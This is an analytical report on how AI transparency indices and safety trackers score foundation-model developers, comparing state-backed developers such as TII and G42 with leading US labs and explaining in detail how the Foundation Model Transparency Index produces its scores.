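# How transparency indices and safety trackers rate state-backed AI developers against leading US labs

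## What do the scorecards measure, and which developers are state-backed?

Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models that many products are built on. Their developers largely decide for themselves what to publish about training data, tests and safeguards. Since 2023, several universities and nonprofits have rated developers on what they publish and whether they keep their safety promises. These ratings, or scorecards, give points, percentages, letter grades or verdicts on individual promises. Most of the rated developers are American companies. A few are state-backed, meaning a government runs them, owns part of them or funds them as a national project.

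Safety ratings can include one state-backed developer and omit another that made the same commitment, as two developers from Abu Dhabi show. G42 is an AI company in which an Abu Dhabi state fund holds shares. In ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, it scored 24% and ranked third of twelve, behind Anthropic and OpenAI (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre that makes the Falcon models, has no score. Both were among the sixteen companies and institutes that agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025 (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archive copy by AGORA).

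SaferAI did not rate TII because it rates only published frameworks, and TII had not published one. A developer without a published framework is therefore left out of SaferAI's ranking rather than placed at the bottom, whereas a list of kept and broken promises counts the missing framework as a failure.

### Disclosure, follow-through and content

The main scorecard for disclosure, meaning whether information is public, is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), which researchers at Stanford began in 2023 and now run with colleagues at other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, yes-or-no questions such as whether a developer discloses the size of its training data. A company earns a point for publishing the information, whatever it shows, so one that reports enormous energy use in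 training gets the same point as one that reports very little.

Two trackers measure follow-through on the Seoul commitments, meaning whether developers did what they said they would do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, of which signatories have and have not published a framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, gave the sixteen original signatories letter grades in February 2025, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). It also found the policies' risk thresholds vague, so its grades probably reflect some judgement of quality as well as whether the companies delivered.

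SaferAI assesses content, meaning what a safety policy commits its company to do. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase like "we may consider", but the researchers did not check whether the company honoured it.

A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 Index, the highest score in the Index's history. IBM also signed the Seoul commitments, but METR notes that it has summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. Cohere, a Canadian developer, published its framework, but Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 8%, the lowest mark of the twelve.

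The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines disclosure, policy content and other factors into one letter grade. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains, including information sharing, safety frameworks and current harms. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators. A D may result from a lack of disclosure, a weak policy or poor results on safety tests, and readers cannot tell which from the overall grade alone.

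### Model cards, safety frameworks and open weights

Much of the evidence for these ratings comes from model cards and safety frameworks. A model card, or system card, describes one model's properties, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards in place. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models, including models it has not yet built. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

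Signatories to the Seoul text commit to publishing frameworks that set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and describe what they will do if a model reaches one. In extreme cases, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

For biological weapons, for example, a model card might report how well a new model answered questions about dangerous pathogens. A framework should set beforehand the level of ability that would require stronger security or stop a release. G42's framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists biological threats and offensive cybersecurity as the first two capabilities the company will monitor for this purpose.

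A developer can publish a framework without a model card, or the reverse. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Alibaba Cloud has no published framework, but the Future of Life Institute credits it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour (behaviour their developer did not intend).

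SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public material, including system cards, but its newer ratings exclude system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues argue that a card may record something a company did only once, while a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing it. They add that counting every publication could favour large companies, which publish more. Both reasons seem sound, but a research institute that documents its models in detail and never writes a formal risk policy now gets no credit for the documentation.

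Open weights are separate from both documents. A developer releases open weights when it lets anyone download and run a model's trained parameters. Outsiders can then test the model themselves, though the parameters reveal little about the data and computing power used to train it. Open weights earn one of the Index's 100 points. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30 points, against 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs, whose flagship models are also open.

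### Which developers have a tie to a state?

TII is the simplest case. Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon Team* states that the institute is part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. In its profile for the STS forum, a conference on science and society, the council says that the Government of Abu Dhabi established it and that it works through TII and two sister organisations. In January 2026, Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’* still described TII as the council's applied research arm.

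G42 is harder to classify. In 2020 the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala transferred two information technology companies to G42 in return for a stake, which G42 said would be a minority one. Mubadala did not disclose the size of the stake, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. G42's executives had described their company as privately owned but declined to name the owners. Mubadala describes itself as a sovereign investor that earns returns for the Government of Abu Dhabi, according to Zawya's *Strong performance by UAE portfolio drives Mubadala’s growth in 2025*. The state therefore owns part of G42 indirectly.

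Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* traces the company's launch in 2018 to the Royal Group of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and lists the American investment firm Silver Lake, which invested $800 million in 2021, among its other shareholders. Microsoft also has a minority stake. Sheikh Tahnoon, who is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, chairs G42's board, and Mubadala's chief executive and Microsoft's president both have seats on it, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. The state probably has more influence than a minority stake would suggest, but these documents support calling G42 at most part-owned by the state, because a business group belonging to a member of the ruling family is not a public body.

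Money from Abu Dhabi also reaches US labs. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX, an investment company that co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round and has invested in xAI and OpenAI, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026). If any investment from people close to a government made a developer state-backed, these three labs might qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish them from G42. A more useful rule is to count only stakes held by the developer's home state.

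Work on a government programme is a weaker tie to the state than ownership. According to the OECD, for instance, South Korea's Ministry of SMEs and Startups secured 264 advanced AI chips under a national project and provided them free to smaller businesses through the cloud company NHN Cloud. Such a role makes a company a supplier to the state but does not change who owns it. Allegations are weaker evidence still. The Future of Life Institute notes that leading Chinese firms face US allegations of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) deny. Even if true, the allegations would not settle who owns either company.

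The table sorts nine developers by these ties. The entries for TII and G42 are based on statements from the developers, their parent bodies or their investors. The other seven are based on general reputation and are provisional. For example, Mistral would move to the part-owned group if a French public bank turned out to own shares in it, as would DeepSeek or Alibaba if either turned out to have a state stake.

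| Tie to a state | Developer | Basis for the entry | Scorecards that cover it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run by a public body | Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | Documented: part of a council of the Abu Dhabi government | Seoul trackers |
| Run by a public body | Apertus project (Switzerland) | Provisional: a project of public research institutions | None of the four |
| Run by a public body | Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Provisional: a government-backed institute | None of the four |
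| Part-owned by state funds | G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Documented: Mubadala took a minority stake of undisclosed size in 2020 | Seoul trackers, SaferAI |
| Part-owned by state funds | Zhipu, or Z.ai (China) | Provisional | Seoul trackers, AI Safety Index |
| Private, at some time linked to a national programme | Naver (South Korea) | Provisional | Seoul trackers, SaferAI |
| Private, at some time linked to a national programme | Mistral (France) | Provisional | Seoul trackers, the Index, AI Safety Index |
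| Private, no known state ownership | DeepSeek (China) | Provisional | The Index, AI Safety Index |
| Private, no known state ownership | Alibaba (China) | Provisional | The Index, AI Safety Index |

### Why "non-US" does not mean "state-backed"

Most published comparisons sort developers by country, but the table suggests that this reveals little about state backing. The 2025 Index covers four companies from outside the United States (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Israel's AI21 Labs), none of which is run by a public body. Wan and colleagues report that US companies score slightly higher than the others, mostly because they publish more about permitted uses of their models and other post-release matters. Because this finding compares companies by where they are headquartered, it is not evidence of whether state-backed developers are more secretive.

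The AI Safety Index has the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem because the three failing grades went to one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral). The index's closest test of state ownership is a comparison of two Chinese companies, Zhipu and Alibaba. Only Zhipu is thought to have state funds among its owners, though the ownership of both needs confirming. The institute gave Zhipu 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. This comparison shows no sign that a state stake raises or lowers a grade, but one pair of companies proves very little.

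Using Chinese companies as a stand-in for state-backed ones also risks confusing the effects of ownership with those of regulation. In its recommendations for Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the institute says that each company's rating largely reflects China's regulatory environment rather than the company's own safety leadership. Regulation applies to private and partly state-owned companies alike, so a comparison by country cannot show whether a gap between Chinese and US labs comes from Chinese law, ownership or neither.

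Ownership might matter independently of region. The Seoul commitments allow a developer to keep some sensitive details from the public, but it should still share them with trusted parties, including its home government. When a government institute such as TII does this, one arm of the state reports to another rather than to an outsider, as a private company would, so public documents become a more important check. The scorecards so far provide little evidence of whether state-backed developers publish such documents. Of the two developers with a documented state tie, only G42 has a SaferAI score for the content of its safety policy, and SaferAI helped write that policy.

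## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index produce a score?

The Index's third edition, for 2025, seems to be the latest. Its researchers released it on 9 December 2025, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an announcement by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame dated 13 October 2026, still treated that edition as current. The scores therefore describe what companies had disclosed about the models that were their flagships in May 2025.

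According to Wan and colleagues, the 2025 edition took a year to produce. The researchers wrote the indicators between January and March 2025, and outside reviewers and the Index's advisory board then checked them. The researchers contacted 23 companies in late April. Companies and researchers prepared the reports in May and June, and the researchers scored them in July and August. Companies could respond in August and September, before the scores were final.

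### The 100 indicators

The Index sorts its indicators into three groups. Upstream indicators cover what went into a model, model indicators cover the model's properties, and downstream indicators cover what happens once people use it.

| Group | Indicators | Topics, with the number of indicators on each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs (upstream) | 34 | Acquiring data (12), processing data (3), properties of the data (5), computing power and its environmental cost (9), training methods (3), cost and staff organisation (2) |
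| The model | 30 | Basic information (4), access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), safeguards (5), release (8) |
| Use and impact (downstream) | 36 | Usage data (5), impact (7), monitoring after release (7), rules for the model's behaviour (4), safeguards in products (5), acceptable use policy (5), accountability (3) |

Every indicator is worth one point, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators the researchers wrote for it. Training data accounts for 20 points and risks for five, although safety questions also appear under safeguards, release and monitoring. A company earns the same credit for publishing how much water it used in training as for publishing the level of risk at which it would withhold a model. The kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul would probably help with only a few points, such as those for risk thresholds, protection against model theft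 and oversight before release.

Each indicator has a name, a question, notes on what satisfies it and a sample answer. The sample answers, which were new in 2025, seem to have guided companies closely, since Wan and colleagues found that almost all of IBM's answers followed the samples' format.

A developer can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the requested information. If it cannot measure its energy use because a cloud provider holds the figures, it can state what it lacks and why. A contract that forbids disclosure, for example of payments for licensed data, can also be a sufficient reason. A developer can earn the point for data workers' pay and conditions by disclosing that it does not know them.

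These exceptions make the Index fairer to companies that depend on suppliers, but they also mean that a high score can include some points for saying "we don't know". A developer with its own computing cluster has no outside provider to name, so it would have to disclose the energy figure. A vague reference to a supplier is not enough. AI21 Labs pointed to its compute providers' sustainability programmes, but Wan and colleagues still list it among the ten companies that disclose none of the key environmental information.

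### One model and two kinds of report

The team judges each company on a single flagship model. Companies that took part chose theirs in consultation with the team, which asked them to consider the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. OpenAI's flagship was o3, Alibaba's was Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's was DeepSeek-R1. Documentation for a company's other models does not count towards its score. Mistral, for example, has released open-weight models, but the team scored it on Mistral Medium 3, which is closed. The Index covers only companies, so it excludes government institutes such as TII.

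The researchers gathered information in two ways. According to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2025), seven companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) wrote their own reports. They had four weeks, or up to six on request, to answer all 100 questions, so that they could collect material from different departments and clear it for release.

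These company-prepared reports are public, so a company can earn a point for a fact it had never published before, such as how many people work on each part of a model. For these seven companies, the Index measures both what they had already published on their own and what they were willing to disclose when researchers asked.

The researchers compiled the reports themselves for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They chose these companies for their importance, with Alibaba and DeepSeek included as leading Chinese developers and Mistral included to represent Europe. They searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings. A Chinese-speaking team member read the Chinese material and ran an extra round of searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that English searches on Google may still have made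 some information from outside the United States harder to find.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of contacted companies agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. None of the Chinese companies wrote one. Company-prepared reports scored about twice as high on average as the others, so differences between Chinese and American scores partly reflect whether a company wrote its own report.

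### What the AI agent found

The researchers also built an AI agent to search for information on the six companies without reports of their own. The agent ran on Claude 4, the same model they were using to score Anthropic, and was limited to the same kinds of sources as the human searchers. Team members then compared the results for each indicator and recorded whether the agent or the humans had found more.

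The agent missed information that the humans had found on 4 to 16 indicators per company (8 on average), and found information that they had overlooked on 8 to 17 (13 on average). It did better than the humans for five of the six companies and tied with them for Alibaba, where each side found more than the other on 16 indicators.

The agent was weakest on data and computing power, where it missed information on up to eight indicators per company and added information on at most one. Wan and colleagues think this is because finding such details requires close reading of a few technical documents. The agent helped much more with use and impact, where it added information on 3 to 14 indicators. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the researchers had to review everything it found before using it.

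The test also suggests that people searching alone miss information. If specialists overlooked something on about 13 indicators per company in 2025, the 2023 edition, which relied on such searches, probably has similar gaps. The effect on scores may have been smaller, because extra information earns a point only if it satisfies the rule.

### From report to total

Two members of the team independently gave each company a 0 or a 1 on every indicator. For 13 companies, this produced 1,300 pairs of scores. The two scorers disagreed on 138 pairs and settled those by discussion.

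Every company, whether or not it had written a report, then received its draft scores and had one week to make a first response. Many later exchanged emails or held video meetings with the researchers. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points between the drafts and the final version. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points.

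Anthropic and DeepSeek did not write reports, but both commented on the ones the team prepared. Company involvement therefore varied across the six team-prepared reports.

A developer's final score is the sum of its points in three categories. IBM, for example, received 34 points for inputs, 28 for the model and 33 for use and impact, for a total of 95.

### Two indicators in detail

The reports on individual companies show how strictly the researchers apply the rules. For each rule, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the wording, the evidence, the score and the reason for the score.

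One technical indicator covers the hardware used for the final training run. To earn the point, a developer must disclose both the type and the number of the main processors it used, with the number accurate to one significant figure. The sample answer is 1,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs (the processors most developers use to train models). A developer gets no point for describing only the hardware it generally uses. It does not have to explain how the processors were connected.

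DeepSeek earned this point by reporting that it used 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs to train V3, the model on which R1 is built, and 512 to train R1 itself. AI21 Labs reported about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. Wan and colleagues note that this answer was less precise than the company's 2024 answer but did not change its score.

Meta's disclosure for Llama 4 falls short of the rule. Meta named the processor, Nvidia's H100, and reported 7.38 million GPU hours, which is the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran. The same total could come from 10,000 processors running for about a month or 5,000 running for about two, so the number of processors remains unknown.

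DeepSeek's results on related indicators show how much the researchers will calculate on a company's behalf. For the length of training, they combined figures from two of its papers to get a total of 67 days and awarded the point. For the amount of computation, they gave DeepSeek a 0, though they noted that an outsider could estimate it from the published GPU hours. The distinction seems reasonable, because the number of days follows from DeepSeek's own figures, whereas the amount of computation also depends on an assumption about how fast the processors worked.

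A developer can also get no point for disclosing a partial figure. DeepSeek published an estimate of $5.576 million for training V3 and reported $294,000 for R1, but it got no point for disclosing the cost of its model because both figures cover only computing. The researchers wanted the total, including costs such as staff and data.

One indicator in the index's group on risks requires a developer to test the model's risks before release and publish the results when the model comes out. A developer earns a separate point for naming the risks. DeepSeek earned that point with a list that included hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), privacy, copyright and discrimination. This was its only point out of five in the group, so it received none for evaluating the risks.

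IBM earned the evaluation point by giving numerical results in its report. On the ATTAQ test, where higher scores are better, it reported 0.87 for deception, 0.86 for violence and 0.81 for leaks of personal information. A developer can earn another point by releasing the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat its risk tests, and only IBM did so.

Wan and colleagues scored IBM on Granite 3.3, but the results they quote from IBM's answer are for Granite 3.0. The quotation may omit results for the newer version. If it doesn't, the researchers accepted tests of an earlier model, which would be lenient for a question about the flagship's own risks.

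Some points depend on how fully a company describes a practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both have bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. OpenAI received a point for publishing extensive details, but Anthropic received no point because it left out key terms.

The indicator on risk thresholds comes closest to the content of a safety framework. Wan and colleagues define these thresholds as the levels at which a developer considers a risk unacceptable, in need of extra checks, or low enough for normal use. As elsewhere in the Index, permissive thresholds can earn the same point as strict ones.

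### Why the yearly averages are not like for like

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents these figures as a rise followed by a fall and states that AI companies grew less transparent. Exame advised more caution because the criteria had changed. That caution is justified, though the change in criteria is only one reason for it.

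| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |
| Who prepared the reports | Researchers | Companies | Companies for seven, researchers for six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked the same questions as the first edition, published six months earlier, but companies now had to submit their own reports. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise in the average score to new information in these reports, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Some of it was modest, such as confirmation from several companies that they used no human labour to create training data. The public learned more as a result, but the rise is weak evidence that companies had become more open in their ordinary publications. The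 average also rose partly because every company in the 2024 edition had agreed to take part.

In 2025 the researchers replaced most of the questions and tightened many of the others. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for a very general description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". It must now list the capabilities it deliberately improved during post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's behaviour. To show that outsiders can repeat an evaluation, it must release the code and prompts. Other changes made points easier to earn. For instance, companies need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and can now get credit for explaining that another party holds the missing information. Measuring how much the changes lowered the average would require scoring the same disclosures under both sets of rules.

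The choice of companies had a large effect that is easier to estimate. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Their average, calculated from the published scores and changes, fell from about 55 to about 49. This fall of 5 or 6 points is about a third of the headline fall of 17. The four companies that were new in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which brought the overall average down from 49 to 40.69. Most of the remaining difference comes from the departure of five companies that had scored relatively well in 2024.

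Even the fall among the nine companies depends partly on who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, though its flagship had also changed from an open model to a closed one. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell by less than 2 points, because large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset losses at the other five.

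Individual disclosures are firmer evidence that some companies became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed that it trained its 2024 flagship model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), but it gave no figure for that model's successor.

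## What do the scores show about gaps in documentation?

DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two Chinese companies in the 2025 edition, scored 32 and 26 out of 100. Both are below the average of 40.69, but so are Meta, with 31, and two other American companies, which tied for last with 14. The table lists all thirteen totals, with three facts about each company that might help explain its score. The last column refers to the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

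| Company | Headquarters | Total | Flagship's weights | Who prepared the report | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | United States | 95 | Open | Company | Signed |
| Writer | United States | 72 | Closed | Company | Signed |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 66 | Open | Company | Not signed |
| Anthropic | United States | 46 | Closed | Researchers | Signed |
| Google | United States | 41 | Closed | Company | Signed |
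| Amazon | United States | 39 | Closed | Company | Signed |
| OpenAI | United States | 35 | Closed | Company | Signed |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | Open | Researchers | Not signed |
| Meta | United States | 31 | Open | Company | Not signed |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | Open | Researchers | Not signed |
| Mistral | France | 18 | Closed | Researchers | Signed |
| Midjourney | United States | 14 | Closed | Researchers | Not signed |
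| xAI | United States | 14 | Closed | Researchers | Signed in part |

These totals match the published average, although Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage of their paper.

None of the four companies based outside the United States is state-run. Alibaba is publicly traded, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns and funds DeepSeek, and AI21 Labs and Mistral are start-ups.

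A company's total score seems to depend more on who its customers are than on its country. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it. Seven companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, offer both a consumer app and direct access for software developers. In total score, the two Chinese companies are typical of this group. They averaged 29, and the other five (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI) averaged about 31.

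### Technical details and safety information

The differences are much larger on individual topics. The next table compares the two Chinese companies with four American ones. It includes Meta because Meta's flagship model also has open weights.

| Topic (number of indicators) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Average of all 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
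| Model information (4) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Computing power (9) | 44% | 11% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| Acquiring data (12) | 17% | 17% | 33% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 31% |
| Properties of the data (5) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Risks (5) | 20% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 37% |
| Usage data (5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 25% |
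| Impact (7) | 0% | 0% | 14% | 29% | 14% | 29% | 29% |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 0% | 0% | 29% | 57% | 71% | 43% | 43% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour (4) | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Acceptable use policy (5) | 60% | 60% | 40% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| Safeguards in products (5) | 0% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Each percentage covers only a few questions. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 75% on model information because they earned three of the four points. Both companies published their model's basic properties, such as its size, described its architecture in detail, and identified the models it derives from. Only IBM and Writer earned the remaining point, for reporting how much time and computing power the model needs to complete a defined task.

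DeepSeek and Alibaba scored higher than the US labs on model information, computing power and properties of the data, which together account for 18 points. DeepSeek earned eight of them and Alibaba five, while Anthropic and Google earned one each and OpenAI earned none. The US labs scored higher on risks, safeguards in the model, usage data, impact and monitoring, which account for 29 points. Anthropic earned 16 of these, OpenAI 14 and Google eight, while DeepSeek earned two and Alibaba none. DeepSeek earned its two points for listing risks and for listing the safeguards added during post-training.

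An outsider can learn a lot about how DeepSeek built R1, but very little about how dangerous the company found it or what has happened since its release. Roughly the reverse is true of OpenAI's o3.

Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of the Chinese companies on safety disclosure, but they are also well ahead of several American ones. xAI also earned none of the 29 points, and Meta earned only four. Google earned a single point on risks, the same as DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues list Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba among the companies that do not disclose which outside parties they hired to evaluate risks.

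The zeros for monitoring cover basic matters, such as how outsiders can report a flaw, whether the company promises not to sue researchers who test its model in good faith, and whether it discloses security incidents. The Index also gives a point for disclosing how a company works with government bodies after release and, under impact, another for disclosing its five largest government contracts. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba earned either point, so readers cannot learn from the Index how closely these companies work with the Chinese state. Amazon also earned nothing on impact.

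DeepSeek and Alibaba, like every other company in the Index, disclosed who may use their models and which uses they forbid. DeepSeek's scores for its acceptable use policy and its rules for the model's behaviour equal OpenAI's. But DeepSeek and Alibaba leave out evidence of what happens under their rules, including how often they enforce them.

On some points, no company gives outsiders enough information to check its claims. None of the thirteen adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's abilities. A model that has already seen the test questions can score well without being more capable, so the capability test results that twelve of the companies published are harder to interpret.

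### What the companies wrote

The individual reports give the reasons for each score of zero or one. On the indicator for the amount of training data, DeepSeek earned the point by reporting 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 and enough detail about later training for the researchers to add roughly 4 billion more. Alibaba also earned it, by reporting 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3. Google did not earn the point, and it justified withholding information about training data partly by the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it.

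Neither Chinese company described the makeup of its data in enough detail to earn a point. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes Alibaba as saying the data covers 119 languages and dialects, but the criterion on languages requires the share of each one. DeepSeek wrote that it had extended its data beyond English and Chinese, but it didn't give shares either.

Google and DeepSeek both scored zero for disclosing the amount of computation used in training, although DeepSeek's answer was much more informative. DeepSeek published processor hours, which at least allow an estimate. Google refused to give any figure, writing that "specific numbers could help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach". It was also concerned about revealing trade secrets to competitors.

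DeepSeek disclosed less about where its data came from. It said it licenses some data under signed agreements but named no supplier. To meet one indicator, a developer must name any web crawler it uses (a program that collects pages automatically) and explain how website owners can opt out. Stanford CRFM found that a user had asked DeepSeek on the code-sharing site GitHub for the crawler's name and received no reply.

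DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which its own model may have learned indirectly. It still received no point for its methods of acquiring data, because it did not distinguish pages it had crawled from existing datasets or fully explain the data used to turn V3 into R1.

The American labs were hardly better on this subject. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has widely reported licensing deals by other developers. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, describing the information as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly". For 33 indicators, Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information, and Google did so for 30. The Index gives a zero both for these answers and for DeepSeek's silence on its crawler, although the answers show that the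 companies chose not to disclose, while the silence could also mean that nobody at DeepSeek thought to publish the name.

Anthropic disclosed far more about how people use its models than DeepSeek or Alibaba did. It published findings from one million consumer conversations with Claude and an analysis of the economic tasks people use it for. The two Chinese companies earned no points for usage data, though both run their own apps and so presumably hold similar records.

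American labs can also disclose less safety information than they did before. In 2024 the researchers credited OpenAI with explaining that it enforced its usage policies for GPT-4 through human reviewers, automated detection, warnings, suspensions and bans. For o3 they found much less detail, including a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules.

### How similar are Alibaba and DeepSeek?

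Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators. No pair of companies in the Index matched on more, and only Midjourney and xAI matched on as many. Wan and colleagues find the overlap between Midjourney and xAI less surprising because each scored 14 points, so they had to match on at least 72 indicators.

Most of the agreement between Alibaba and DeepSeek also comes from indicators on which both scored zero. Their totals imply that they matched on 88 indicators, with both earning the point on 23 and both missing it on 65. Alibaba matched xAI on 84, but both earned the point on only 12 of those. Alibaba and DeepSeek are therefore more alike than the counts of 88 and 84 suggest, because they also publish many of the same things.

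DeepSeek and Alibaba differed on 12 indicators. DeepSeek earned the point on nine, three of which concern computing power. Alibaba earned the other three for explaining how it numbers and retires versions of its model, offering outside developers protections against attacks, and offering additional protections to business customers. Alibaba may have earned these points because it is a large cloud provider whose business customers need this information, but that is a guess based on one company.

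The similarity might suggest a common Chinese approach to disclosure, or it might equally come from open weights, since both companies publish the technical information people need to run a downloaded model. Meta agreed with Alibaba on 75 indicators and with DeepSeek on 71, more than with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon. Open weights probably explain part of the similarity, but the two Chinese companies agree with each other more than either does with Meta.

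### Missing risk thresholds

Seven companies disclosed risk thresholds. Wan and colleagues name Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI among the companies that did not. At least three of the four non-US companies disclosed none, compared with at least two of the nine American ones. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, which call for such thresholds.

DeepSeek published neither the results of risk tests nor the level of risk it would have found unacceptable. This omission is more serious than leaving out water use or staff numbers, because readers cannot tell whether R1 passed its safety tests comfortably, passed them narrowly, or faced any test that it could have failed.

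### The EU Code of Practice

Companies that signed the EU Code, counting xAI, scored an average of 11.2 points higher than those that did not. Most of the difference came from information about use and impact. No company from outside Europe and the United States had signed, so both Chinese companies were in the lower-scoring group.

The eight signatories averaged 45 and the five other companies 33.8, but this gap of about 11 points depends heavily on individual companies. Excluding IBM reduces it to about 4 points, while excluding AI21 Labs, which scored 66 but didn't sign, raises it to about 19. Counting xAI, which accepted only part of the Code, as a non-signatory also raises it to about 19. With so few companies, the gap is weak evidence that signatories are more open.

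The scores are even weaker evidence that the Code made companies disclose more. Wan and colleagues believe that it had not affected how much companies disclosed, because it appeared midway through their work and penalties under the AI Act had not yet begun. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, also helped write the Code, which might have given him a reason to credit it, but the paper does not credit it with increasing disclosure. The paper does suggest that the Code influenced what some companies wrote about, since Google added harmful manipulation, a risk the Code identifies, to its safety framework.

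The AI Act itself may eventually have more effect on the Chinese companies' scores. It requires developers that offer models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they have signed the Code. The researchers aligned their questions about data with the official template for this summary, so a developer that completes it properly should earn points it now misses. The Act otherwise requires little public disclosure, and a company can comply with much of it by giving documents to regulators.

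### Why do the companies disclose different things?

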